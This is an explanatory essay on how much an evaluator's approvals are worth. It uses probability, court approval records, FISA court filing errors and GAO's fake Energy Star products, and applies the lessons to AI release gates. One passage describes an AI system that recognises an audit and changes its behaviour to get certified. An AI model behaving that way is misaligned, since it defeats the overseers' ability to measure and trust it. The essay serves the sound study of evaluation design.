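# Can a judge that always approves the system it evaluates be trusted? Independent evaluators and the design of approval gates

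## What an approval tells you

An evaluator, or judge, is a person, organisation or program that gives a verdict on a system, such as whether a drug is fit for sale, whether a factory keeps to its pollution limit or whether an AI model is ready for release. The verdict is usually used at a gate, a decision point that a system may pass only if it meets stated conditions. Courts, regulators and certification schemes have long run gates. Companies that build AI models now run them too, when deciding whether to train a model further, use it in their own work or release it to the public.

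An evaluator that approves nearly everything may have seen only good systems, or it may be unable to recognise a bad one or unwilling to reject it. All three explanations produce the same list of approvals. Elementary probability shows how much evidence an approval provides in each case, and why the list is little help in telling them apart.

### The parts of a gate

A judge can err by approving a system that should have failed (a false pass) or by rejecting one that should have passed (a false fail). *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026), an analysis of how strict the gate for releasing an AI model should be, defines both errors against the true state of the candidate, which the tests detect only imperfectly. The false-pass rate is therefore the share of bad systems that are approved, which is easy to confuse with the share of approved systems that are bad. A judge that approves one in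 five bad systems can still be right in about 98 of 100 approvals if few of the systems it evaluates are bad.

A gate should be judged on both its false-pass rate and its false-fail rate. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software agents whose work must pass a check before it counts as finished, notes that a gate which rejects everything has a false-pass rate of zero and is worthless. It considers a gate that accepts everything worse, despite its having no false fails, because that gate also issues certificates. Between these extremes, a designer has to trade one error against the other. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) measured this trade-off on programs that generate an answer, check it and then decide whether to release it. A rule based on the model's momentary confidence released an answer on 77% of the tasks that the program could not solve. A statistical rule with an explicit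 error limit of 20% did so on under 7% of them, while releasing answers on 99% of the solvable tasks. Tightening the limit to 10% eliminated the false releases but held back answers on almost a quarter of the solvable tasks.

A gate has five parts, and each can fail while the others work. One is the criterion, the condition the system must meet. The criterion may combine several tests, for example by requiring four passes out of five. According to *The Price of Correlated Tests*, this is acceptable only where the tests are noisy measures of the same property; each mandatory requirement needs its own check.

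An approval also depends on the evidence the judge sees. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), a paper on certifying AI systems, gives the example of a system that fails in 6% of its real uses, more than the rules permit, and faces an audit of 400 test cases. If the system cannot tell the audit from ordinary use, the auditor certifies it by mistake 0.2% of the time. If it always recognises the audit and adapts its behaviour, the figure is 74%. The auditor's honesty and the strictness of the criterion are the same in both calculations.

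The evaluator who weighs the evidence is often a different party from the decision-maker who acts on the verdict, and a decision-maker who can overrule the evaluator may make a good evaluator irrelevant. The remaining part is the default, which is what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. *LabourCrew* (2026) describes a program that drafts opinions on labour law and has to keep its expected rate of false passes below a set limit. If no pass mark satisfies the limit, the gate "fails closed" and rejects every claim. The formula is also stricter when there is little evidence. With a limit of 5%, the program needs at least 19 test cases before it may release anything, even if it made no mistakes on them. If the gate instead approved claims when the evidence was inconclusive, a developer would do best to supply as little evidence as possible.

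### Bayes' rule and three judges

Suppose 10% of the systems that reach a gate are unsafe, and three judges are available. A careful judge passes 99% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. A lenient judge passes every safe system and 90% of unsafe ones. A rubber-stamp judge passes every system.

Out of 1,000 systems, 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe. The careful judge approves 891 of the safe systems and 20 of the unsafe ones, so about 2.2% of its 911 approvals are mistakes. The lenient judge approves all 900 safe systems and 90 unsafe ones, so about 9.1% of its 990 approvals are mistakes. The rubber stamp approves everything, so its approval leaves the risk that a system is unsafe at 10%.

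Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the same answers in a form that is easier to reuse. The starting belief, written as odds, is nine to one that the system is safe. These odds are multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the verdict is if the system is safe than if it is unsafe. For a pass from the careful judge, the ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.20, or 4.95, so the odds rise to about 45 to one.

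| Judge | Passes, of safe systems | Passes, of unsafe systems | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Risk after a pass | Risk after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 99% | 20% | 4.95 | 2.2% | 90% |
| Lenient | 100% | 90% | 1.11 | 9.1% | 100% |
| Rubber stamp | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% | never refuses |

Doctors use the same arithmetic to read diagnostic tests. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a patient from a population in which 2.5% of people have glaucoma. When an eye scan with a likelihood ratio of 20 comes back positive, the patient's probability of having the disease rises only to about 38%, which the paper notes is worse than a coin toss. On the paper's scale, a ratio above 10 is large, one between 2 and 5 is small, and a ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged.

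By that standard, even the careful judge's approval is modest evidence. Nearly 98% of the systems it approves are safe, but so are 90% of all the systems submitted to it. A high safety rate among approved systems therefore doesn't prove that the judge is good, because that rate also depends on how many of the submitted systems were safe.

Likelihood ratios from several tests can be multiplied together. Parikh and colleagues do this with a pressure reading, an examination of the optic nerve and a scan, which together raise the probability of disease from 2.5% to almost 99%. The multiplication assumes that the tests err independently, so two judges that share a blind spot provide less evidence than two that don't.

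### When a pass should change the decision

Whether a risk of 2.2% is low enough depends on what is at stake. Let a safe release be worth B and let an unsafe one cost H, both compared with not releasing. If the probability that the system is unsafe is p, a release is worth (1 − p)B − pH on average. That is positive only when

p < B / (B + H).

Medicine uses the same rule, stated as a minimum probability instead of a maximum risk. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces it to Pauker and Kassirer. Under their model, a doctor should treat once the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating the sick and H is the harm of treating the healthy. Replacing "the patient has the disease" with "the system is safe" and "treat" with "release" gives the limit on risk.

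With B = 1 and H = 19, the limit is 5%, so the starting risk of 10% is too high to release the system. A pass from the careful judge brings the risk under the limit and changes the decision. A pass from the lenient judge lowers the risk only to 9.1%, which is still far too high, and a refusal just confirms the decision not to release. The lenient judge's verdicts carry some information, but at these stakes they are no more useful for the decision than the rubber stamp's, which have no use at all. A judge that passes every safe system would have to pass fewer than 47% of the unsafe ones to be useful here.

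The lenient judge would be useful if the stakes were lower. If H were 5, the limit would be about 17%, it would make sense to release by default, and each of the judge's ten refusals per 1,000 systems would prevent a bad release. A weak judge can therefore help catch bad systems when release is the default, even if its approval is useless for justifying a release that would otherwise be unacceptable.

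The rule gives the right limit only if the numbers in it are right. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same uncertainty twice, which happens when the definition of a disease already includes the outcome that the treatment should prevent. The same mistake is possible at a release gate. If "unsafe" means that the system will cause a disaster, H is the full harm of the disaster, but if it means that the system could cause one, H has to be that harm multiplied by the chance that it happens. Djulbegovic and colleagues also let the decision-maker give harms more or less weight than benefits, so it matters who makes the decision. A developer that would bear only 4 of the 19 units of harm would calculate a limit of 20% and release the system at the starting risk, without using a judge.

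### Why a long record of passes settles little

The reasoning so far assumes that the judge's error rates are known, but an outsider usually knows only that the judge has approved everything so far. Suppose it has approved twenty systems in a row. A rubber stamp would always produce this record. If 10% of systems are unsafe, the careful judge approves 91.1% of all systems and has about a 0.16 chance of producing the same record. If 1% are unsafe, the chance is about 0.70.

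An observer who began with even odds would, in the 10% world, now think a rubber stamp about six and a half times as likely as a careful judge. In the 1% world the odds would be only 1.4 to one, and reaching ten to one would take about 128 consecutive passes. The observer seldom knows which world it is. The overall pass rate depends on three unknown quantities (how many systems are bad, how many of those the judge passes, and how many good ones it passes). Counting approvals can't separate these quantities, but sending the judge systems known to be bad can.

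The share of bad systems also depends on which systems people choose to submit. The classic treatment of this problem is *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, in which Priest and Klein (1984) argued that the disputes that reach trial are not a representative sample of all disputes. In their model, every case lies on a line, the legal standard is a point on that line, and each side estimates the case's position with some error. The parties go to trial only when the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of that chance by enough to cover the extra cost of a trial.

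Parties seldom disagree enough to go to trial when a case is clear. Klerman and Lee give an example in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025). If the plaintiff places the case exactly on the legal standard and the defendant places it one standard deviation lower, the plaintiff estimates a 50% chance of winning and the defendant estimates the plaintiff's chance at 16%, a gap wide enough to make a trial likely. If both estimates shift two standard deviations in the defendant's favour, the chances become 2.2% and 0.1%. The parties then nearly agree and settle, so the cases that reach court are mostly close ones.

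Priest and Klein predicted from this that plaintiffs would tend to win about half of all trials when both sides have equal stakes, whatever the legal standard. Most studies have found other win rates. The basic claim about selection has held up much better, though the direction of the selection varies. Klerman and Lee cite a study of medical malpractice in which 10% of the claims that involved a real medical error went to trial, against 23% of those that did not, so the stronger claims were less likely to reach trial. The selection ran in the opposite direction among private criminal prosecutions in thirteenth-century England, where juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the cases that the parties had fought out and 37% in those they had tried to settle.

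Like a litigant who can predict the verdict, a developer may hold back a system it expects the gate to reject. If developers hold back nine in ten of their unsafe systems, the share of unsafe systems at the gate falls from 10% to about 1.1%, and even the careful judge will probably approve the next twenty. Developers may be holding these systems back because of the judge, in which case a near-perfect pass rate is a sign that the gate works. Replacing the judge with one that approves everything would barely change the pass rate, but developers might start submitting more unsafe systems once they noticed.

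Japan's criminal courts show how much investigation it can take to choose between such explanations. They convict more than 99% of defendants, and a personnel office can penalise judges whose rulings it dislikes. Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2001), in *Why is the Japanese Conviction Rate so High?*, examined the careers and opinions of 321 judges and found that those who acquitted had worse careers afterwards. But the judges whose careers suffered had acquitted on statutory or constitutional grounds, often in politically charged cases, and not because they found that prosecutors had charged the wrong person. Ramseyer and Rasmusen prefer the explanation that prosecutors are short of staff and bring only the most obviously guilty defendants to court.

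The 99% rate is also high partly because it includes defendants who admitted guilt, according to the *Symposium on Making Sense of the Carlos Ghosn Case*, published by USALI, an American institute that studies Asian law. In contested cases the rate is just over 96%, compared with about 83% in the United States. Only 320 of 79,704 US federal defendants were acquitted at trial in the 2018 fiscal year. An approval rate that mixes contested and uncontested cases is close to meaningless.

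Approval records can still be informative. Klerman and Lee show that, under plausible assumptions, win rates at trial can reveal something about the legal standard because selection is only partial. Priest and Klein had thought they could not. A difference in approval rates between two judges who see similar cases is informative, and so is a change in one judge's rate over time. But the inference needs a comparison, which twenty approvals from a single judge do not provide.

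### What a refusal tells you

The lenient judge's approval is unhelpful, but its refusal proves that the system is unsafe, because it passes every safe system. When the careful judge refuses, there is still a 10% chance that the system is safe. *The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) presents a general theory of advice in which effects of this kind make it rational, under some conditions, to consult an adviser with a known bias, even if biased advice is no easier to get than other advice. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the idea to foreign policy, where a leader whose adviser recommends against a known leaning learns something that a neutral adviser could not have conveyed.

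Voters seem to reason this way. *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) found that in American presidential elections, a newspaper's endorsement of the Democrat moved readers less when the paper leaned left than when it was neutral or leaned right, and the same pattern held for Republicans. According to a summary by Brown University (2011), the *New York Times* endorsement of Al Gore and the *Dallas Morning News* endorsement of George W. Bush in 2000 each persuaded less than 1% of readers to switch, while surprising endorsements, in the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Denver Post*, had the largest effects.

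The argument has two limits. First, a refusal is strong evidence only if the judge almost never refuses a safe system. If the lenient judge rejects 1% of safe systems through clerical error, then out of every 1,000 systems it refuses nine safe ones and ten unsafe ones. A refusal, which was proof that a system was unsafe when the judge made no such errors, is now correct only slightly more than half the time. Second, the judge still approves the other 90 unsafe systems, and the strength of its refusals gives no protection against those.

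The direction of the bias matters too. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) extends Calvert's model to a game in which the adviser knows the project's value and chooses what to report. Suppose a policy maker leans one point in favour of a project whose unknown additional value lies anywhere between −4 and +4. An adviser biased three points against it will object unless that value exceeds 3. The policy maker expects the objection, finds the project still worthwhile on average, and goes ahead. An adviser who shares the policy maker's leaning objects only when the value is below −1, and that objection stops the project. The objection that changes the decision therefore comes from the adviser who leaned towards approval. In this model, the best adviser for a policy maker who only wants information is one with exactly the same leaning.

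Those being judged can do this arithmetic too. *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer* (Gill and Sgroi, 2011) models a firm that picks the reviewer of its own new product. Reviewers differ in toughness but have the same expertise, measured as the gap between the probability that a good product passes and the probability that a bad one does. The lenient judge has a gap of ten points and is the softest judge possible with that gap. The toughest passes one safe system in ten and no unsafe ones, so its approval proves that a system is safe. In the model, the firm always picks either the softest or the toughest reviewer. It picks the softest, the "yes-men" of the paper, when customers already know a good deal about the product, and may prefer the toughest when the product is new to them and their first impression is poor.

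### Three sources of bias

So far we have described judges only by their error rates, but the remedy for a high false-pass rate depends on its cause.

An evaluator may benefit from approving a system because it owns shares in the developer, or because the developer pays its fee and will choose next year's evaluator. The developer may also control the evaluator and be able to edit the report, withhold evidence or dismiss the author. Even a sincere evaluator may miss what the developer missed, because it learned from the same sources and uses the same tests.

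The causes differ in how easily a reader can correct for them. When an evaluator's interest is public and its direction is clear, a reader can discount its approvals and pay attention to its refusals, as Calvert's argument suggests. Control is harder to correct for, because outsiders don't know which verdicts are the evaluator's own. Suppose the developer can dictate one in three of the careful judge's verdicts and always dictates a pass. The false-pass rate rises from 20% to about 47%, and the risk after a pass rises from 2.2% to just under 5%, the limit for release in the earlier example. With slightly more developer control, a pass from the careful judge would no longer justify a release. Shared errors are worse in one respect, because the evaluator has no leaning to correct for and doesn't see the problem that should have led it to refuse, so the reader never gets that informative refusal.

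A fully independent verdict is free from the interests, control and errors of the party evaluated. Rules about ownership, payment and dismissal can protect it from the party's interests and control, but not from its errors. An outside firm with no financial tie to the developer will still repeat the developer's mistakes if it runs the developer's own tests. Avoiding shared errors requires different methods or different information, which may be hard to get while also keeping the evaluator free from the developer's interests and control. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) analyses a leader who can consult two advisers. One is aligned with the leader but knows less or repeats what others have said. The other is better informed but more biased. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first drop the aligned adviser to keep the informed one truthful,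 and only later drop the informed one. An evaluator of AI systems can face a related trade-off, since the people who know a model best tend to work for the company that built it.

A pre-specified criterion is a pass condition written down before anyone knows the results. It doesn't change the evaluator's motives, but it removes some of the opportunity for them to affect the verdict. If the careful judge has three tests and can decide afterwards which one counts, an unsafe system needs to pass only one of them. When each test has the judge's usual error rates and errs independently, the false-pass rate rises from 20% to about 49%. The risk after a pass is then 5.1%, which is over the limit, even though no test has become weaker and nobody has falsified a result. Naming the decisive test beforehand brings the risk back to 2.2%.

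A written criterion also lets outsiders check the verdict. If a system passes without meeting the criterion, anyone who can see the criterion and the results can tell, without guessing at motives. But the criterion itself may be poor. A developer that writes its own can set it so low that every system passes, and an evaluator who applies it faithfully will then approve them all.

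## The US surveillance court that rarely refuses

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has approved almost everything the US government has asked of it, even though applicants cannot dismiss its judges and Congress wrote the standard for approval into law in 1978. Its eleven members are federal district judges appointed by the Chief Justice. They take turns in Washington ruling on requests for wiretaps and searches to gather foreign intelligence. Congress created the court after a Senate committee found that the executive branch had long spied on Americans because of their political views.

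To get an order, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target is using, or is about to use, the account, phone line or building in question. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) lists what an application must contain, including a sworn statement of the facts by the official applying. The judge normally hears only from the government, and the target doesn't know about the request. Courts handle ordinary search warrants the same way.

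About once a year from 2008, the court also reviewed the rules for a much larger programme under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). That section let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate order for each target.

The Justice Department's annual reports for 1979 to 2012 record a total of about 34,000 applications and roughly a dozen refusals. The Justice Department (2026) told Congress that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance and modified the proposed orders in eight of them.

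### What happens before a ruling

Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, defended this record in two letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee. He mainly argued that the department counts only final applications, and that much of the court's work happens earlier.

The government normally submits a near-final draft application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft against the law, often calls the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge that identifies any weaknesses. The judge forms a preliminary view, which the staff lawyer passes on to the government. The government can then add facts, narrow its request, ask for a hearing, file the application unchanged or drop it. If it drops the draft, the department's statistics do not count this as a refusal.

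The court had only just begun to measure how often this process changes anything. From July to September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted, not counting typing corrections. The changes were either to the information the government provided or to the powers the court granted. Walton warned that because the exchanges are mostly informal, it "can be a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone caused it.

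Stephen Vladeck, a law professor, told CIO, a trade magazine, that the figure was "practically useless" without a better idea of what the court was pushing back on. Texas Public Radio (2013) worried instead that the court's staff might be working too closely with the government's lawyers, whom they could meet two or three times a week, though Walton's letter gives a range that goes down to once or twice a month. The drafts also let the government preview the verdict. Weak applications drop out, but the government learns what the judge needs to read before it commits to a final application, and it may respond with better evidence or only better wording.

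Walton also pointed out that judges refuse ordinary criminal wiretaps even less often, in only five of 13,593 cases between 2008 and 2012. This shows that a very high approval rate is normal when a judge hears only one side, but not that the approvals are correct. Ordinary wiretaps also face a later check, because the law usually requires the government to tell the target afterwards, and a defendant can challenge the evidence at trial. Intelligence surveillance seldom faces that check. In 2025, the government gave notice in only six criminal proceedings that it intended to use certain information obtained under FISA, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies.

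### Two official counts

A 2015 law, the USA FREEDOM Act, requires the federal courts to publish their own figures. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts a draft as refused if the government abandoned it after learning that the court would not grant it. It has a separate category for partial refusals, in which the judge approves some targets, places or methods but not others. The table compares the courts' count with the Justice Department's for wiretaps and physical searches. The Justice Department's row covers only final applications that included electronic surveillance.

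| Count | Applications | Granted as proposed | Modified | Refused in part | Refused in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts, 2024 | 308 (one still pending) | 228 | 64 | 15 | 0 |
| Courts, 2025 | 257 | 157 | 82 | 15 | 3 |
| Justice Department, 2025 | 250 | 242 | 8 | not reported | 0 |

By the courts' count, judges modified or refused 39% of applications in 2025, compared with 26% in 2024. The three full refusals were probably drafts that never became final applications, since the department counted 254 final applications of both kinds, three fewer than the courts' total. Full refusals were more common when the court was busier. In 2017, it received 1,614 applications of all kinds and refused 26 in full and 50 in part.

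A modification can be minor or important. The Administrative Office counts an order as modified if the judge shortens the surveillance, adds a reporting requirement, changes the rules for handling Americans' information or changes the description of the target. It doesn't count cases in which the government only added facts to its application at the court's prompting. Walton's 24.4% includes such cases, so the two measures can't be joined into one trend. Even the rise between 2024 and 2025 could be due to either stricter judges or worse applications.

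The figures do show that the court doesn't sign whatever it receives, and it can also refuse on the central legal question. In a January 2025 opinion released by ODNI, the court turned down an FBI request to use a classified surveillance technique because the bureau had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places or accounts it wanted to watch.

### Errors in the files

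In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four successive applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general published a review of them in December 2019. National Review quotes its finding of "at least 17 significant errors or omissions". The investigators seeking to monitor Page had significant information that they failed to give the department's lawyers, and much of it contradicted or weakened the case for surveillance.

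Written questions in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Inspector General's Report on Alleged Abuses* (2019) summarise how this happened. FBI case agents gave the department's lawyers wrong or incomplete information and failed to identify important issues for discussion. The Inspector General found no evidence of intentional misconduct by the agents but found their explanations unsatisfactory. An FBI lawyer, however, doctored evidence to have the surveillance renewed in 2017, The Washington Times (2019) reported. The lawyer had altered an email to indicate that Page had not been a source for another US agency.

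The Justice Department, which had submitted the applications, later conceded to the court that the last two had not established probable cause, so by its own account those two approvals were false passes.

Page's case was politically unusual, so the Inspector General then sampled 29 other applications to monitor Americans and lawful residents. Since 2001 the FBI has required its agents to keep a file with a supporting document for every factual statement in an application. The Inspector General reported in March 2020 that the files for four applications were missing and that the other 25 all had errors or inadequately supported facts, with an average of about 20 each (Gordon, 2020).

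In a final report in September 2021, the Inspector General counted more than 400 breaches of the file-keeping procedure in the same 29 applications. Of the files for about 7,000 applications approved since 2015, about 180 were missing or incomplete. By then the department had reported 209 errors in the 29 applications to the court, and it considered four of them material.

The court would probably have approved most of the 29 applications with the errors corrected, because a statement without a supporting document may still be true and a wrong date seldom decides a case. But the department judged for itself how important its errors were. The audit compared the statements in each application with the supporting file, so it was not designed to find facts that agents had left out of both, and omissions were among the most serious failures in the Page case.

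### A careful judge with an incomplete file

The careful judge from the earlier example passes 99% of good applications and 20% of bad ones, and one application in ten is bad. If the files for half of the bad applications lack the facts that make them bad, those applications look exactly like good ones, so the judge passes 99% of them. The overall false-pass rate then rises from 20% to about 60%, and the risk that an approved application is bad rises from 2.2% to 6.3%.

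If the judge caught every bad application whose file reveals the problem, the risk would fall only to 5.3%, because the remaining false passes come from files that look fine. If applicants kept the damaging facts out of every bad file, even an honest, independent and thorough judge would pass 99% of bad applications, the same share as good ones, and approval would carry no more information than a rubber stamp's.

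An agent who believes in a case may leave out a contrary fact because it seems unimportant, without intending to mislead the judge. The judge sees the same file as if the agent had hidden the fact deliberately. Any evaluator that gets its evidence from the party it evaluates has this problem, including an outside assessor of an AI model who sees only what the developer provides. Reading the file more closely helps only if the file contains some trace of what is missing.

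The court has few ways to get information beyond the file. It can demand more information and question a witness, but the witness comes from the agency that wants the order. Its rules require the government to report its own misstatements as soon as it discovers them, which again depends on the applicant. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that only the government can appeal the court's decisions. This leaves nobody to appeal a wrongful approval.

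### Outside advocates

The 2015 law gave the court a way to hear another side. When an application raises a new or significant question of law, the court must appoint an outside expert, called an amicus curiae, unless it finds this inappropriate. It may also appoint one in any other case. In 2024 Congress extended the requirement to the yearly review of Section 702, unless an appointment would probably cause undue delay. Once the court appoints an amicus in such a review, it has at most 60 days to rule, barring extraordinary circumstances. Under that deadline, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2025) had until 18 March to decide on rules that the government submitted on 17 January.

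Appointments are rare. The Administrative Office counted seven in 2024, shared among five people. There were 352 applications that year, besides the Section 702 reviews. There may have been fewer than seven cases with an advocate, because two advocates in one case count as two appointments, as does one advocate who appears both in the court and on appeal.

Advocates can make a difference, and the court had appointed one before it refused the FBI's request in January 2025. But that case depended on a new legal question. In a 2018 case described by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, two advocates also argued about law, urging a narrow reading of the word "facility", which determines what a single order may cover. The flaws in the Page applications were factual. The court would have had to appoint an advocate only if the applications had also raised a new or significant legal question,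 and an advocate reading the same file would have had the same difficulty as the judge, because finding the omissions required access to the FBI's own records.

Reformers have proposed letting advocates see everything the court sees and appeal its decisions. Advocates would still not see facts that the FBI never submitted. The Congressional Research Service says a right to appeal may be unconstitutional, because a person normally needs to have suffered an injury to appeal, and an advocate has suffered none.

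Congress had a chance to change the system in 2026, when Section 702 was due to expire. In April it passed a ten-day extension, and *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) credits this to lawmakers from both parties who were holding out for reform. A further extension ran until 12 June. The House rejected another on 11 June (EPIC, *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, 2026), and the section lapsed for the first time since 2008. Collection continues for now, because in March the court approved the programme for a year and the law lets existing orders run until they expire.

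The main dispute in Congress is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search messages collected under Section 702 for those of Americans. The bureau now approves these searches internally. Negotiators had not settled by 18 November whether to revive Section 702 through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A warrant rule would send more decisions to judges, but they would still get their facts from the FBI.

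If Congress doesn't restore the section, the government will generally need a separate order for each target once the current approval expires. The programme had about 350,000 targets in 2025, while the court's individual orders for electronic surveillance covered fewer than 1,000 people.

### Which explanation fits

The evidence best fits a court that reads its files closely but can't see what the FBI has left out. Such a court would often change drafts and approve nearly all final applications, including the Page applications. Selection explains part of the approval rate, as it does in Japan's criminal courts, because the government drops or repairs applications it expects to fail. But that screening relies on the same facts the court sees, and in the Page case important information did not reach even the Justice Department's lawyers.

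No one yet knows how often the court wrongly approves surveillance. Reviewers from outside the Justice Department could take a random sample of approved applications, compare each with the FBI's complete case records, and add whatever the agents left out. A second judge, unaware of the first decision, could rule on each corrected version, which would show what share of approvals were mistaken. To calculate the false-pass rate, the reviewers would also need to count the bad applications among the drafts the court turned away.

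The court's records may already contain other useful data. Most applications go to whichever judge is on duty that week, so over several years the judges should see broadly similar cases. This makes their modification rates worth comparing. The court could publish these rates without naming the judges, and separate the orders that removed a target from those that only added a reporting requirement.

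The court could also test its staff lawyers by mixing old applications with known omissions in among the new ones. The lawyers could not see the missing facts, but the test would show how often their questions uncovered them.

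## Fake products sent to the Energy Star programme

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, ran a test of this kind on the Energy Star label in 2009 and 2010. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created the label in 1992 to help shoppers find energy-efficient products, and the Department of Energy began helping to run it in 1996. By 2009 more than 40,000 models carried the label. Approval was worth money because federal agencies had to buy products with this label or a similar federal designation, and buyers of many labelled products could claim tax credits or state rebates.

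GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators invented four manufacturers, each with little more than a website, a rented mailbox and a mobile phone. All four became partners in the programme within two weeks, without a phone call or a visit. The investigators then submitted 20 products that did not exist, with made-up energy figures that met the programme's requirements. The programme certified 15, rejected two, and had not responded about the other three when the investigation ended.

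One of the 15 was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Its model name was "Black Gold", and it was described as "easy on your electric bill, and surprisingly quiet". The application went through an automated online tool, which called for human review only when the figures looked unusual. The clock's figures were plausible, and EPA officials agreed that probably nobody had read the description. Another approved product was a room air cleaner, shown on the invented firm's website as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it.

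### What the programme checked

For most products, the programme compared the manufacturer's figures with its requirements but did not check whether the figures were true. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. When the investigators claimed that a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than any on the approved list, an official emailed to ask whether the figure was right. The investigators said it was, and the programme certified the product. Nobody questioned a similar claim about a heat pump.

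Only four of the 20 products needed verification by an outside body.

| Evidence the programme required | Products | Certified | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside verification | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The manufacturer's own figures | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |

Both rejections were in the small group. Two rejections made at random among the 20 products would both fall in that group about 3% of the time. The investigators claimed that a designated laboratory had tested their ventilating fan, but officials asked the laboratory and learned that it had not. A light bulb was rejected for lack of a similar certification. The one that got through was the air cleaner. Its form required a file number from a safety laboratory, which the investigators left blank, and officials accepted an assurance by email instead of asking the laboratory.

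Even a rejected product might have carried the label, because all four firms could download the certification labels before the programme had approved any of their products.

### What planted failures measure

Nobody knew how many bad products manufacturers had submitted, but GAO knew that all 20 of its own submissions were bad. A planted failure is a case like these, known to be bad and given to an evaluator to see whether it gets caught. The share of planted failures that pass is a direct estimate of the false-pass rate, regardless of what manufacturers submit.

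The estimate for Energy Star is 75%, or 88% without the three unanswered applications. With 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval around the 75% runs from about 51% to 91%. This interval is only a rough guide, because GAO chose the products for variety and not at random. But all of it lies above 47%, and in the earlier example, where an unsafe release lost 19 times what a safe one gained, a judge had to pass fewer than 47% of bad systems to be useful.

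A few planted failures can also distinguish a careful judge from a rubber stamp. The careful judge in the earlier example passes 20% of bad systems, so it would pass two planted failures in a row only 4% of the time, while a rubber stamp would always pass both. Two passes shift the odds towards the rubber stamp by a factor of 25, whereas twenty ordinary approvals shifted them by a factor of 6.5 at most. A single rejection rules out a pure rubber stamp, so Energy Star was not one, since it rejected at least one of the fake products.

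Fake products are also a cheaper way to check the programme than real ones. Testing a real product means buying and measuring it, whereas GAO knew the right decision on each fake product before it sent the form.

### How many catches are enough

Suppose an evaluator catches all n planted failures. If its false-pass rate is f and each catch is independent of the others, the chance of this perfect record is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on f is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, since an evaluator with a higher rate would have been even less likely to catch them all. Solving for f gives

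f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. An evaluator that catches 20 out of 20 could still have a false-pass rate as high as about 15% (14% by the exact formula). If it catches only 19, the rate could be as high as 22%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 catches with no misses.

The bound needs to be lower when the stakes are higher. Five catches in a row are enough to show that a judge's miss rate is below the 47% limit, because the exact formula then gives an upper bound of 45%. But suppose that releasing an unsafe system does 999 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good, and that 10% of systems are unsafe. A judge that passes every safe system would then have to pass fewer than 0.9% of the unsafe ones before its approval justified a release. Showing that takes about 330 catches without a miss. A few dozen planted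 failures can therefore reveal a bad evaluator, but they are too few to show that one is good enough to guard against disasters.

### When planted failures mislead

The bound holds only if the evaluator treats planted cases like any others. An evaluator that recognises a planted case can examine it with unusual care, and its record then shows how it behaves when it knows it is being tested. GAO used names and contact details that nobody could trace back to it. In Graham's *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher*, a news report, an investigator explains that the team began with fairly common products and submitted odder ones only after those were approved.

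That order suited the purpose. Rejecting a petrol-powered alarm clock would have shown very little about whether the programme could catch a refrigerator with a slightly exaggerated rating, but approving the clock was strong evidence that its checks were weak. An obvious fake can expose a weak evaluator, but catching one is almost no evidence that an evaluator is strong.

Planted fakes can show how reliable an evaluator is only if they resemble the real failures, with each kind in roughly the same proportion. In the surveillance court example, the careful judge passed about 60% of bad applications because half of them had files that showed no trace of the problem. Someone who tested that judge only with files that did reveal the problem would have measured a rate of 20%. Using more files of the same kind would have made that estimate more precise but no more accurate. Researchers who plant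 flaws in AI models to test auditors have the same problem, since they can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of.

Planted failures also say nothing about false fails, so a complete test needs some good products as well.

### What the test says about real products

Officials defended the programme by pointing to checks on products already in shops, which GAO had not tested. One official also argued that the approvals posed no problem for consumers because the products didn't exist, Green Building Advisor reported. A better objection is that GAO showed a fraudster could get the label, but not how often real products with the label failed to meet the programme's requirements.

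Other evidence was reassuring. For the EPA Office of Inspector General's *ENERGY STAR Program Integrity Can Be Enhanced Through Expanded Product Testing* (2009), a federal laboratory tested 120 labelled units, two each of 60 models of printers, monitors and DVD or audio equipment. All met the requirements except the two units of one printer model.

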